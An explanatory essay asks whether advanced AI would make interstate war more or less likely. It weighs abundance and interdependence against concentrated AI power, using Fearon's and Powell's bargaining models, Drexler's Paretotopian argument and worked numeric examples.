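# Would advanced AI make war between states more or less likely? Abundance, interdependence and concentrated power

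## The two claims and why states fight at all

Interstate war is large-scale armed conflict between the forces of two or more states. Scholars of international relations and AI researchers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence would make it rarer or more common. Some expect AI to make states so much richer that war would no longer be worthwhile. Others expect the most capable AI to end up in one state, and fear what that state or its rivals would do next. The dispute does not cover civil wars or the separate danger that AI systems might take control from people.

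Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across almost all fields, but definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five papers written for the research organisation RAND and a University of Pennsylvania centre, each with its own definition of AGI. Most of these definitions describe a system that performs a wide range of important tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The political scientist Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, also requires that the system can improve itself. Expectations of explosive growth and of sudden military transformation both rely on this extra condition.

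In December 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence. A few researchers thought that AGI had already arrived, and many expected it within a decade. The United States and China led the field, and private companies developed the American systems. AI coding agents, programs that write software with little supervision, were doing a crucial part of the engineering for new AI systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that this may be the early stages of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

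No state has yet held a commanding lead over a rival in superintelligence, and no economy has grown at the rates either camp imagines, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from formal models, wars fought over other things, and expert judgement. Rendall and colleagues, who set out both the hopeful and the alarming case, think the effects on international relations are very hard to predict because nobody knows how the technology will develop or how societies will respond.

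### Abundance

Abundance here means a very large rise in the total goods and services available, brought about by AI. The argument is that production climbs steeply as AI does or speeds up a growing share of all work, including research. Each state then has more to lose, because a war would interrupt a much larger income. It also has less reason to seize land, ore or oil, because these would add little to what it could have by staying at peace. States also have more to trade with one another, which deepens their economic interdependence, meaning the trade, investment and supply ties that would be costly for both sides to break. The trade step borrows from an older thesis, the commercial peace (also called the capitalist peace), which holds that trade, open markets or developed market economies make war between states less likely.

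Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, offers a simple model of the argument. The prospect of vastly larger resources weakens the motive to grab a bigger share, though he concedes that the wish for power over others remains a problem. If the steps hold, states could treat AI as friendly competition, in which each side can gain from the other's progress and neither expects falling behind to be ruinous. Rendall and colleagues add that AGI might also promote peace in ways that do not depend on wealth, by helping inspectors monitor arms control agreements, reducing misjudgement by leaders, and letting states make binding promises.

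The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that states will have less to seize. Growth makes some things cheap but leaves others scarce, and AI raises the value of whatever it needs, including advanced chips. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and many people already feared that China and the United States would go to war over the island.

### Concentration

The opposing argument starts with one state getting to highly capable AI first. Because AI can speed up AI research, a small lead may grow into a large one. Rivals come to expect the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. A rival may then attack the leader's AI programme before the gap widens, or the leader may use force or threats to keep the gap from closing. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent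 AI* argues that a nation close to superintelligence would be an emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage to avoid ceding power.

People disagree about whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. To gain one over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to overcome that power's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a state would gain such an advantage if it alone had superintelligence. A reader who had spent part of a year on the question replied with an estimate below 10%.

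The risk of war, though, may depend more on whether governments believe the advantage is achievable than on whether it is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that it is, but they still take the danger seriously because a government that fears for its country's survival may accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining the advantage. They also note that writers who have studied such an attack differ enormously on how likely it is. Mueller explains part of this disagreement. Fear or ambition must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must also fail, meaning that leaders consider the probable consequences and decide to attack anyway. Much of the writing on AI and war concentrates on the motive and covers the decision only briefly.

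A third position accepts that one state may gain a large lead but denies that this is dangerous. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American predominance after the Soviet collapse was durable and peaceful. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about AI, that a "healthy lead" for democracies provides a margin for error. On this view, the danger lies in the contest for the lead, and a large, settled lead might itself keep the peace.

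"Concentration" also has three meanings that writers often confuse. Concentration among states means that few states hold the most capable AI, or the chips and energy it needs. The argument above depends on this meaning. Concentration among companies means that few firms hold them, and concentration within a government means that few people inside one state control them.

Concentrating AI in a few companies does not necessarily give any state a lead, since a firm might refuse to serve its government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* treats whether firms or the state should govern AI as an open question in the United States, while in China the Communist Party is plainly in command. But rival states may not distinguish between a firm and its government. Patell and Guest point out that the American government already buys AI from the leading firms, and that Chinese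 military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a measure of American state power.

Concentration of power within a government would affect war differently, by changing who has to consent to it. Fisher warns in *Liberty by Design* that automating the armed forces and the executive without new checks would give leaders enormous power over their own citizens. This could happen even in a state with no lead over other states.

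### Why a settlement should exist

War destroys lives and wealth whoever wins. If two governments could foresee roughly how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that outcome at once and avoid the destruction. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made the failure to reach such agreements the central puzzle about war. He argued that a full explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching a deal that both preferred, not just why fighting looked attractive to a leader.

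Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B prefers any that gives A less than 70, because B then gets more than 30. Both therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

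Political scientists call this set of peaceful settlements the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and the costs of war are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, so the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 20, whatever the odds of victory. If A's chance of winning were 80%, the range would move up to between 70 and 90. Relative strength determines how much each side gets but not whether a deal exists, so a lopsided balance of power, in AI or anything else, is not by itself a reason for war.

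The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Leaders must not prefer a chance at everything to a guaranteed share. And what the states are fighting over must be divisible. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, setting aside cases in which leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. He thought such cases were very important in practice, and concentration of power within a government could make them more common.

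The abundance claim concerns the costs of war, which Fearon measures relative to the value of winning. They rise when war would do more damage or when victory would bring less. If AI-driven growth raised each side's cost in the example from 10 to 25, the range would widen from 50–70 to 35–85, giving negotiators far more room for error. But a deal that both sides preferred to war existed before the growth too, and states have fought many wars despite such deals. Abundance makes a settlement easier to find but does not remove whatever keeps states from finding or trusting one.

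### How bargaining fails

Fearon gives three reasons rational states might still fight: private information combined with incentives to bluff, commitment problems, and indivisible stakes.

Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve that its rival does not. If B, in the example, puts its chance of winning at 65% but A puts B's chance at 40%, B will hold out for 55 and A for 50, which is together more than the prize of 100. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating and knows that the other does too. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders were willing to compromise, but the Russians had little idea how good the Japanese forces were. Japan could not have convinced them by announcing its strength, and explaining how it planned to win could have spoiled the plan.

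AI could make this worse. Delaney notes that satellites can count tanks and estimate the size of a data centre, but they cannot show which algorithms run inside it, and developers may keep their best models to themselves. Spies inside the rival's project would help a state find out. A new technology can also make leaders overconfident. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* points out that Germany in 1914 expected its railways and industry to bring a quick victory over France, and warns leaders against expecting the same from a partial lead in AI. Some of Germany's confidence was bad judgement, which Fearon's account of rational states leaves out.

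A commitment problem arises when a deal would suit both sides now but one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to prevent it. States are in a similar position when attacking first brings a large advantage once war seems near. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first and a 45% chance if B does, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. A will then refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 65, and B only if A gets no more than 55, so no deal can hold, even though both sides would prefer some deals to war. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every deal, even in July 1914. He thinks it more likely that they narrow the range of deals that can hold, which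 makes other disputes harder to settle.

A preemptive attack answers an enemy attack believed to be imminent. A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's strike on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example of preemption, and its 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a standard case of preventive attack. Fearon judged preventive motives to be more common and more important than preemptive ones. He traced preventive war to a commitment problem, since a rising state cannot commit itself to making only modest demands once it is strong. The declining state may fight even if it does not expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

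The fear about AI is mostly a fear of preventive war, and Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for AGI. (Delaney calls the war he has in mind "pre-emptive", but he describes a preventive one.) The motive comes from a first-mover advantage, which is the benefit of developing or adopting a technology before a rival. This differs from a first-strike advantage, because a state might gain a great deal from building AGI first and nothing from attacking first. Its rivals could still be tempted to attack while they had the chance. Delaney stresses that the superintelligence itself alarms them less than the absence of any guarantee about its use. If the leader could bind itself to share the wealth and leave other states alone, they would have reason to prefer its success to a nuclear war.

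Fearon himself considers indivisible stakes the least convincing of his three explanations for war. His example is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could occupy and which France and Prussia went to war over in 1870. Most disputes have many parts, and states can pay each other to even out a settlement, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. His argument matters for AI because only one state can hold a decisive strategic advantage, which makes the prize look impossible to split, but the benefits could be shared if other states could rely on the holder to keep sharing them.

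The two claims therefore concern different parts of the same model. Abundance widens the range of acceptable deals, while an expected shift in power makes it harder to trust any deal within that range. Both can be true at once, and which effect is stronger depends on how much war would cost by the time a rival saw the lead coming and how much that rival expected to lose. Even good estimates of both would not yield a firm prediction. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out among states that meet them is partly a matter of chance.

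## Models in which abundance removes the reason to fight

In the basic bargaining model, the prize has a fixed size. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, asked how the incentives change when the prize is about to become vastly larger. He gave an early answer in a London talk in 2018 and a fuller one in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The name comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is Pareto-preferred if it leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and a Paretotopian future would come close to meeting that standard for everyone alive today.

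### From a fixed total to a thousandfold one

Suppose two actors, A and B, each hold 0.5 of a total of 1. While the total stays fixed, A can gain only what B loses. Drexler values these holdings with logarithmic utility, under which every doubling is worth the same, so going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. If A seizes 0.4 from B, A gains about 0.85 of a doubling and B loses about 2.3 doublings, so the seizure does more harm than good overall. But A does not bear B's loss, so their interests remain opposed.

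If the total grows by half, to 1.5, an equal split gives each side 0.75, so both gain. But A could do much better by taking 90%, which would give it 1.35 and leave B with 0.15, less than a third of what B holds now. If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each side 500. If A takes 90% of that total, B still gets 100, which is 200 times its present holding. Drexler pointed out in his talk that one party could then take a very large share and everyone would still be far ahead of where they started.

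No leader has ever faced this choice. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives 3.5% a year as the typical rate of world growth. At that rate, an economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and about 200 years to grow a thousandfold.

### Sharing or seizing

Drexler argues with diagrams, but a simple gamble shows how strong the effect is. A can share the expanded total equally, or it can try to take 90% of it. If the attempt fails, A gets none of the growth and keeps only its present 0.5. Trying pays if A's chance of success is higher than

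(value of sharing − value of failing) ÷ (value of seizing − value of failing).

Measured in doublings from 0.5, sharing a thousandfold expansion is worth 9.97 and a successful seizure is worth 10.81. A should therefore attempt a seizure only if its chance of success exceeds 9.97 ÷ 10.81, or about 92%. With a 50% expansion, the values are 0.58 and 1.43, and the threshold is about 41%. Under linear utility, where every extra unit is worth the same, the thresholds are lower, and growth beyond a thousandfold would barely raise them. The table gives these results and two variations.

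| Chance of success above which seizing 90% pays | 50% expansion | 1000-fold expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, failure leaves A with 0.5 | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic utility, failure leaves A with 0.5 | 41% | 92% |
| Logarithmic utility, failure leaves A with 0.05 | 82% | 94% |
| Logarithmic utility, failure leaves A with a tenth of the new total | 73% | 73% |

Under logarithmic utility, a bigger share is just as appealing once everyone is rich. Going from 500 to 900 is worth 0.85 of a doubling, exactly as much as going from 0.75 to 1.35. The 92% reflects the greater loss from failing, which rises from about half a doubling to about ten.

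Drexler recognises the problem in a note to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Under a purely logarithmic utility function, doubling an income of $100,000 is worth as much as doubling a windfall of $100 million, though most people would be far more eager for the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on people's situation when they judge it, and that from today's position the difference between half and 90% of a vast total looks small. This argument is separate from the one about risk and requires a utility function that levels off faster than the logarithm. If utility approaches a ceiling, and the shortfall from that ceiling is inversely proportional to holdings, the thresholds become about 53% and more than 99.9%.

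The last two rows of the table show that the threshold depends heavily on how much A loses if its attempt fails. In the third row, a lost war also destroys 90% of what A already has. The threshold is then 82% even with modest growth, and the thousandfold expansion raises it only to 94%. Abundance therefore adds less caution between two nuclear powers, which already stand to lose almost everything, than between states that would lose little in a failed war.

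In the fourth row, the growth happens whoever wins, and the loser gets a tenth of it. The threshold is 73% however large the growth is. Abundance deters A only if fighting would put A's access to it at risk. A long war between the countries that make the world's chips and AI systems would probably threaten that access, but a cyberattack on one laboratory or a brief clash at sea might not.

The prospect of riches makes A wary of starting a fight, but it also makes B reluctant to fight back. After a thousandfold expansion, B could accept a tenth of the total and be 200 times richer than it is now. If failed resistance would leave B with 0.5, then on the logarithmic scale B should resist only if resisting gives it a better than 77% chance of an equal split. Drexler argues that trying to take everything provokes opposition, and that the risk of conflict makes the attempt a losing bet. But A may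 come to count on B's reluctance, and the result could be peace on terms that A dictates.

### What the argument takes for granted

The calculation treats the whole expansion as one decision, and *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* states explicitly that the argument depends on this. Real growth would come in stages. A thousandfold expansion amounts to about 17 successive expansions of 50%, so a government that looked only one stage ahead would face the 41% threshold each time and never reach the 92% threshold. A government that looked further ahead would count more of the future growth as something it could lose. Very fast growth strengthens the argument, because more of the gain falls within the period that a leader cares about.

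Leaders must also understand the prospect of abundance before they act on it. In a 2018 talk, Drexler complained that the technologies officials found credible did not overlap at all with those that physics allows. He wanted researchers to draft agreements in advance, partly through unofficial talks between countries, so that governments would have a plan when events discredited their old assumptions. Fighting over resources in the South China Sea, he suggested, would then look absurd. The plan would work only if each government believed that its rivals saw the future the same way. Evidence strong enough to convince a government that AI will make everyone a thousand times richer would probably also convince it that AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a further difficulty that Drexler does not address in the talk.

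The most demanding assumption is that one actor's resources need not threaten another's safety. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes this assumption but leaves the case for it to other work. In his talk, Drexler linked it to the security dilemma, in which two parties build weapons for defence, each sees the other's as a threat, and an arms race follows. Systems that were effective in defence but useless for attack would offer a way out. Whether anyone can build them depends on weapons technology and inspection, and even a thousandfold rise in wealth would not guarantee it.

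Defensive intentions may not be enough to keep the peace either. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A state that arms to deter its rival has to keep paying for those arms, which makes peace worth less to it. War then becomes more attractive, so the rival has to arm more in turn. Unlike the usual security dilemma, this spiral does not depend on states being unsure what others want, so reassuring words would not end it.

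Better defences might not always help. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended Fearon's model and found conditions under which a greater advantage for attackers leads to better outcomes, contrary to the common assumption among scholars that it makes the world more dangerous. Drexler's route out of the arms race is plausible, but the models do not guarantee it.

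### What stays scarce

The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that stay scarce however much an economy grows. The philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal's examples are pristine nature, urban housing, attractive jobs and high status. Even if AI might build houses almost for free, it can't put more of them in the centre of Paris. In *The Mirage of Abundance*, Tyssedal argues that AI, like earlier technologies, therefore cannot end scarcity, and that the remaining conflicts of interest will give people reasons to misuse powerful AI.

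His argument concerns conflicts within societies, but states have positional goods too. Only one state can control a strait or a holy city, and only one can be the strongest. Drexler offered a partial reply in his talk, where he imagined everyone getting richer while the order of wealth stays the same, so that billionaires build starships and the poorest people have orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but not a government that wants to change its rank. He also said that people object to others' wealth and security largely because the owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense. If he is right, much of what looks like competition for status comes from fear, and would fade if wealth stopped being a threat to others.

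If some things remain scarce, states will keep quarrelling over them, but they will not necessarily fight. If growth makes war ten times as costly and leaves the value of a disputed island unchanged, the island is much less worth fighting for. But scarce things tend to gain value as people get richer, as city housing has. If the island also becomes ten times as valuable, the incentive to fight for it is unchanged. The effect could differ from one prize to the next. AI might reduce the value of an oil field by making other energy cheap, and raise the value of a strait that chips and machinery pass through.

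Some scarce things would also be little use to a conqueror. *What will be scarce?* considers an economy in which machines can reproduce everything people make but human labour does not disappear. If customers kept paying extra for a human teacher or musician, that labour would stay scarce, but an invading army would gain little by seizing it.

Many wars are not fought over resources. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concedes that resource competition is only one cause of war, and that religion, ethnicity, grievance and fear now drive conflicts largely on their own. Drexler thinks competition for resources lies at the root of these conflicts, but he expects its effects to persist indefinitely even if the competition ended. A government that regards an island as part of the nation does not value it as a share of total income, so it would not give up its claim even if it became a thousand times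 richer. Abundance can still deter such a government by giving it more to lose from war, without removing its reason to fight.

Growth may also reduce the output a state must give up to fight a war. A more productive economy loses more output for every worker and machine it diverts to war, but it needs fewer of them to win. If AI improved weapons faster than it improved civilian industry, a state could give up less output to conquer another, even as peace became more rewarding.

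### Gains compared with a rival's

Growth can make every state richer while some gain more than others. Scholars of international relations argued through the 1980s and 1990s about how much this matters. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about absolute gains, meaning how much better off they become, and were hopeful about cooperation. Structural realists assumed that states care mainly about relative gains, meaning how much more they gain than their rivals, and expected conflict.

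Joseph Grieco put the realist view in a formula. If a state gains *V* from a deal and its partner gains *W*, the deal is worth *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*) to the state, where *k* measures how much it minds a gap. If a deal brings state A 60 and state B 40, it is worth 40 − 20*k* to B, so B accepts only if *k* is below 2. Multiplying both gains by a thousand leaves that threshold unchanged because the gap grows in proportion, so abundance alone would not make such a government more willing to accept the deal.

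The source of *k* is therefore what matters. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) argued that scholars had been wrong to trace the difference between the two camps to different preferences. In his model, states care only about their own absolute gains. They still avoid deals that favour a rival when force is usable and fighting would bring only small losses, because the rival could later use its lead against them. When the losses from fighting would be large enough to rule out force, cooperation becomes possible again, even though the states' preferences have not changed.

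In an invented example, states A and B have 100 each, and a trade deal would raise A to 160 and B to 140. A's lead would give it a 70% chance of winning a later war, in which the winner takes all 300.

- If war costs each side 20, A expects 0.7 × 300 − 20 = 190 from attacking, which beats the 160 it has in peace. B expects only 70. B does better to refuse the deal and stay at 100, where the two are evenly matched and neither gains by attacking.
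- If war costs each side 60, A expects only 150 from attacking and leaves B alone. B can sign the deal and keep its 140.

Now suppose growth makes every holding ten times as large, but war still costs each side 60. A has 1,600 in peace but expects 2,040 from war, so it attacks. War would have to cost A more than 500 to deter it. In this example, growth prevents war only if the damage from war rises with wealth. Drexler takes this for granted when he assumes that a failed grab forfeits the expansion.

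*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) takes up Powell's reasoning in a blunt critique of the debate. It argues that if concern about relative gains results from the dangers a state faces, scholars should explain how strong that concern is rather than assume it. It also criticizes the model both camps used, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In the paper's version, each player loses 1 a round if both cooperate and 5 if both betray. Over three rounds, each loses 3 through cooperation or 15 through betrayal, which is roughly the liberal case for patience. But a player who can eliminate the other is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because there may be no second round. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage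 from AI has the same reason to doubt that patience will be rewarded.

Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases, partly because a state that turns down a good deal to hold back one rival falls behind all the others that keep trading. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on the assumptions that troubled Grieco. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, Mosher (2003) objected that the standard analysis still rested on two hidden, inaccurate assumptions.

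Even if Snidal's result is right, it is only somewhat reassuring about AI, because the United States and China are well ahead of everyone else, and the contest for the most capable systems looks more like a game between two players than one among many. His reasoning applies better to trade in the products of AI, which could involve dozens of countries.

### When competition can stay friendly

Friendly competition depends on a growing total and, on Powell's account, on what the leading state could do with its lead. The Open University's *China and the USA* notes that even many realists expect a state's concern about relative gains to be strong when it faces a powerful and hostile rival, and weaker when the other state seems less of a threat. The same trade deal can therefore look like good business with one country and a security risk with another.

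The pattern of trade may also affect how threatening a rival's wealth is. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov modelled two adversaries that can spend resources on arms. When the two trade with each other and both benefit, they arm less in total. When each trades only with a friendly third country, opening trade makes them arm more. If the same holds for AI, two rival blocs that grew rich separately would be less safe than two that grew rich by trading with each other, even if total output were the same.

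Friendly competition over AI is difficult because so much of the technology is general-purpose. A lead in making cars does little for a country's armed forces, but an AI system that speeds up research or writes software can do so for a weapons programme as well as for a hospital. Governments could perhaps compete peacefully to sell the best medical AI while treating the race for the most capable systems as a threat to their survival, but the two competitions would be hard to separate if the same laboratories and chips served both.

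The weaker state must also expect to keep growing. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) model a powerful state that can hold back a weaker one's economy and cannot credibly promise not to. In their model, war becomes more likely as the weaker state's own sphere of influence shrinks and as the institutions that restrain the powerful state weaken. A country that depended on a rival for chips or access to the best AI could be in this position. Even if it were growing faster than ever, it might still have reason to fear that its rival would cut it off.

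## Models in which a shift in power leads to war

A strong state can fear what a rising rival will do after overtaking it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that this fear can cause a war even when both sides fully know each other's strength and aims. The rising state would make concessions to avoid the war, but it can't commit to honoring them once it is stronger.

Powell deliberately assumed perfect knowledge. In most models of war based on private information, a state that knew exactly what its rival would settle for would always rather concede that much than fight. He thought this was a strange account of 1939. Britain had been unsure how much Hitler wanted, and it moved towards war as it became surer, because it learned that he wanted more than it would concede.

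### How a coming shift causes a war

Two states share a stream of benefits. They can agree on how to split the current period's benefits, but no agreement about later periods is binding. Either state can fight at any time, and the winner takes the rest of the stream, less whatever the war destroys.

To avoid war, a rising state must offer the declining state at least as much as the declining state could get by fighting now. The rising state can hand over all of today's benefits and promise more later, but the declining state won't believe a promise that would leave the rising state with less than it could by then take by force. If today's benefits and the believable part of the promise are together worth less to the declining state than a war now, it attacks.

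According to Powell, war follows when the rise in what one state could secure by fighting is larger than the bargaining surplus, the value that both sides together save by keeping the peace. He had proved a more general theorem two years earlier in *The Inefficient Use of Power*. For very patient states, war requires the rising state's chance of victory to jump by more than *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. The jump must exceed about 11 percentage points if war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and 25 if it destroys a fifth. Between evenly matched states the jump can't exceed 50 points, so neither would start a preventive war that destroyed a third or more of the stakes.

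Less patient states are easier to appease, because they give more weight to what they receive today. Suppose the benefits are worth 1 per period, and each period of delay reduces a benefit's value today by 10%. All present and future benefits are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The states are evenly matched, and the declining state would lose 1 by fighting, whether it won or not.

- If it fights now, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.
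- If it waits, it gets at most 1 today. From the next period its rival will offer only what it could then get by fighting. If its chance of winning has fallen to *q*, that is 10*q* − 1, or 0.9 × (10*q* − 1) in today's terms.

It therefore fights if 4 is more than 1 + 0.9 × (10*q* − 1), or when *q* is below about 0.43. A fall of seven percentage points is enough to start a war, even though the rising state has offered everything it has today.

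How fast a state declines matters more than how far. If the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 50% to 44%, 37%, 29%, 21%, 12% and then zero, one step per period, the rising state could concede enough to prevent war at every step. But a drop from 50% to 40% in a single period would start a war. By this reasoning, an intelligence explosion is dangerous because it could compress many of these steps into one period, before the rising state has had time to concede much.

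### When growth makes it worse

Raising the cost of war has little effect in this example until the cost is very high. If it rises from 1 to 3, the threshold drops only from 43% to 41%, because a higher cost also weakens the declining state's bargaining position later, when it has to bargain under the threat of war. At a cost of 4, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 to the declining state, which is no more than it can have today in peace. At that cost or higher, it won't fight, however far its chances of winning are going to fall.

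Now suppose AI will make the benefits ten times as large from the next period on. The whole stream is then worth 91. If the loss from war is still 4, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 91 − 4 = 41.5, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (100*q* − 4). The declining state fights if *q* is below 0.49. With this growth, a state that would otherwise never have fought will fight over a drop of little more than one percentage point.

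| Cost of war to the declining state | Fights if its chances fall below (no growth) | Fights if its chances fall below (tenfold growth from next period) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% |
| 4 | never | 49% |
| 40 | never | 45% |
| 44.5 or more | never | never |

Growth can therefore strengthen the motive for preventive war unless the cost of war grows too. In this example the cost has to grow slightly faster than the benefits, because the rising state can make concessions only from today's small total, while the declining state is worried about a much larger future one. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell makes a related point about hard times, when there is too little at hand to buy off an opponent.

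The exact thresholds depend on which state keeps the savings from avoiding war. The example follows Powell's later chapter in assuming that the rising state makes every offer and keeps all the savings. If the declining state kept them instead, and war cost both sides the same amount, the declining state would fight below 23% in the first case, where war costs 1, and below 41% after the growth, where war costs 4. Without growth, a war costing 4 would still never be worth fighting.

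In Powell's 2006 model, war destroys a share of the benefits, so the loss grows with wealth. Like Drexler's gamble, this assumption is more plausible for a long war than for sabotage or a few missiles aimed at data centres, which a government worried about a rival's AI would probably consider first.

All these figures value benefits linearly. Logarithmic utility, which Drexler used to argue that abundance makes states cautious, lowers the share of the benefits a state would need to stay at peace, though not to zero. Suppose the loser of a war is left with 0.05 per period whether or not the growth happens, and ignore the other costs of war. At even odds, a state with linear utility would want about half of the stream to stay at peace. A state with logarithmic utility would settle for 22% of a stream of 1 and only 7% of a stream of 10, because losing the war would also mean missing the growth.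 The rising state would therefore have to promise much less to keep the peace.

The rising state still has to keep its promise, however. The declining state would settle for less than 1% of the larger stream once its chance of victory had dropped to 10%, and a rising state free to renegotiate would offer no more than that. Abundance makes it easier for the rising state to be generous, but the declining state can't count on it to be.

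A declining state may fight even if its fall is not certain. Suppose it sees some chance that its odds of winning will drop to zero next period, and otherwise expects them to stay even. In the original example, it fights if that chance is above about 17%. After the tenfold growth, with a war cost of 4, the threshold is about 2%. Patell and Guest expect promises of restraint to work best when rivals are unsure whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage or abuse it, since the promises then need only keep rivals' fear below the level at which they would act. Growth could lower that level considerably.

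### Other shifts with the same effect

Powell found the same mechanism behind two problems that Fearon had treated separately. When attacking first brings an advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so shifts power against itself. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect AI to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, while Fearon doubts that it could overcome the countermeasures. They argue that even an unfounded worry that AI could do this might make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

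The other problem arises when states bargain over sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives way becomes weaker and may then have to give way again. Fearon showed that the states in such a model never fight as long as each small concession shifts power only a little. War requires a concession that shifts power sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass. Powell added that this shift has to be large if war destroys a substantial share of the benefits. Advanced chips might be such a case. A state could sell its rival ordinary chips for years without much effect, then find that one more concession let the rival train a far more capable AI system.

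Shifts of power inside a country can also lead to war abroad. In another of Powell's models, a ruling faction must give its domestic opponents some minimum share of the state's resources, and winning a war improves its chances of staying in office. Suppose the faction has a 70% chance of winning, and victory would raise its chance of keeping power from 50% to 90%. If it must give its opponents 40% of the resources, it would fight only if the war would destroy less than about a tenth of what is at stake. If it must give them only 10%, it would fight a war that destroyed up to about 31%. Concentration of power within a government could therefore make war more likely even if the balance of power between states stayed the same, because holding office would be worth more.

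Even without a shift in power, a state may prefer war to paying for deterrence indefinitely, as in Fearon's model of arming. Powell gives the example of President Eisenhower, who wrote to his secretary of state in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An open-ended AI race could impose similar costs on governments.

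### Doubts about the mechanism

Powell was cautious about how often shifts in power are large enough to cause war. Such a shift must exceed the large amount that peace would save, and a state that sees one coming can usually offset part of it by spending more on arms. The strongest statistical support he could cite came from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control try to lock in their policies first. The theory suits legislatures because a few seats can transfer all the power at once, and Powell left open how important the mechanism would be elsewhere. A sudden AI breakthrough is one of the few developments that might shift power between large states as fast as an election shifts it between parties.

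Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why a rising state would not simply limit its own future strength. States have accepted demilitarised zones and given up weapons programmes to do this. A country ahead in AI could in principle slow down or accept limits, but whether other states would believe it depends on inspection and enforcement as much as on its motives.

The value of attacking also depends on what a war would settle. In the example, the winner takes the whole future, so fighting permanently ends the declining state's problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) objected in *The Armed Peace* that theories of this kind did not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This gap is large for AI, because an attack that burned down data centres would leave the researchers, the algorithms and much of the industry, and the leading state could start again with a new grievance.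 If an attack only postpones the shift, it is worth much less than it is in the model.

### Parity and preponderance

Scholars have long disagreed about whether peace is more secure when power is balanced equally or unequally. Balance-of-power theorists expect equality to keep the peace, because neither side can be confident of winning. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski took the opposite view in 1958. In his power transition theory, a dominant state maintains an international order that suits it, weaker states tolerate that order, and war becomes likely when a dissatisfied state grows strong enough to challenge the dominant state's position.

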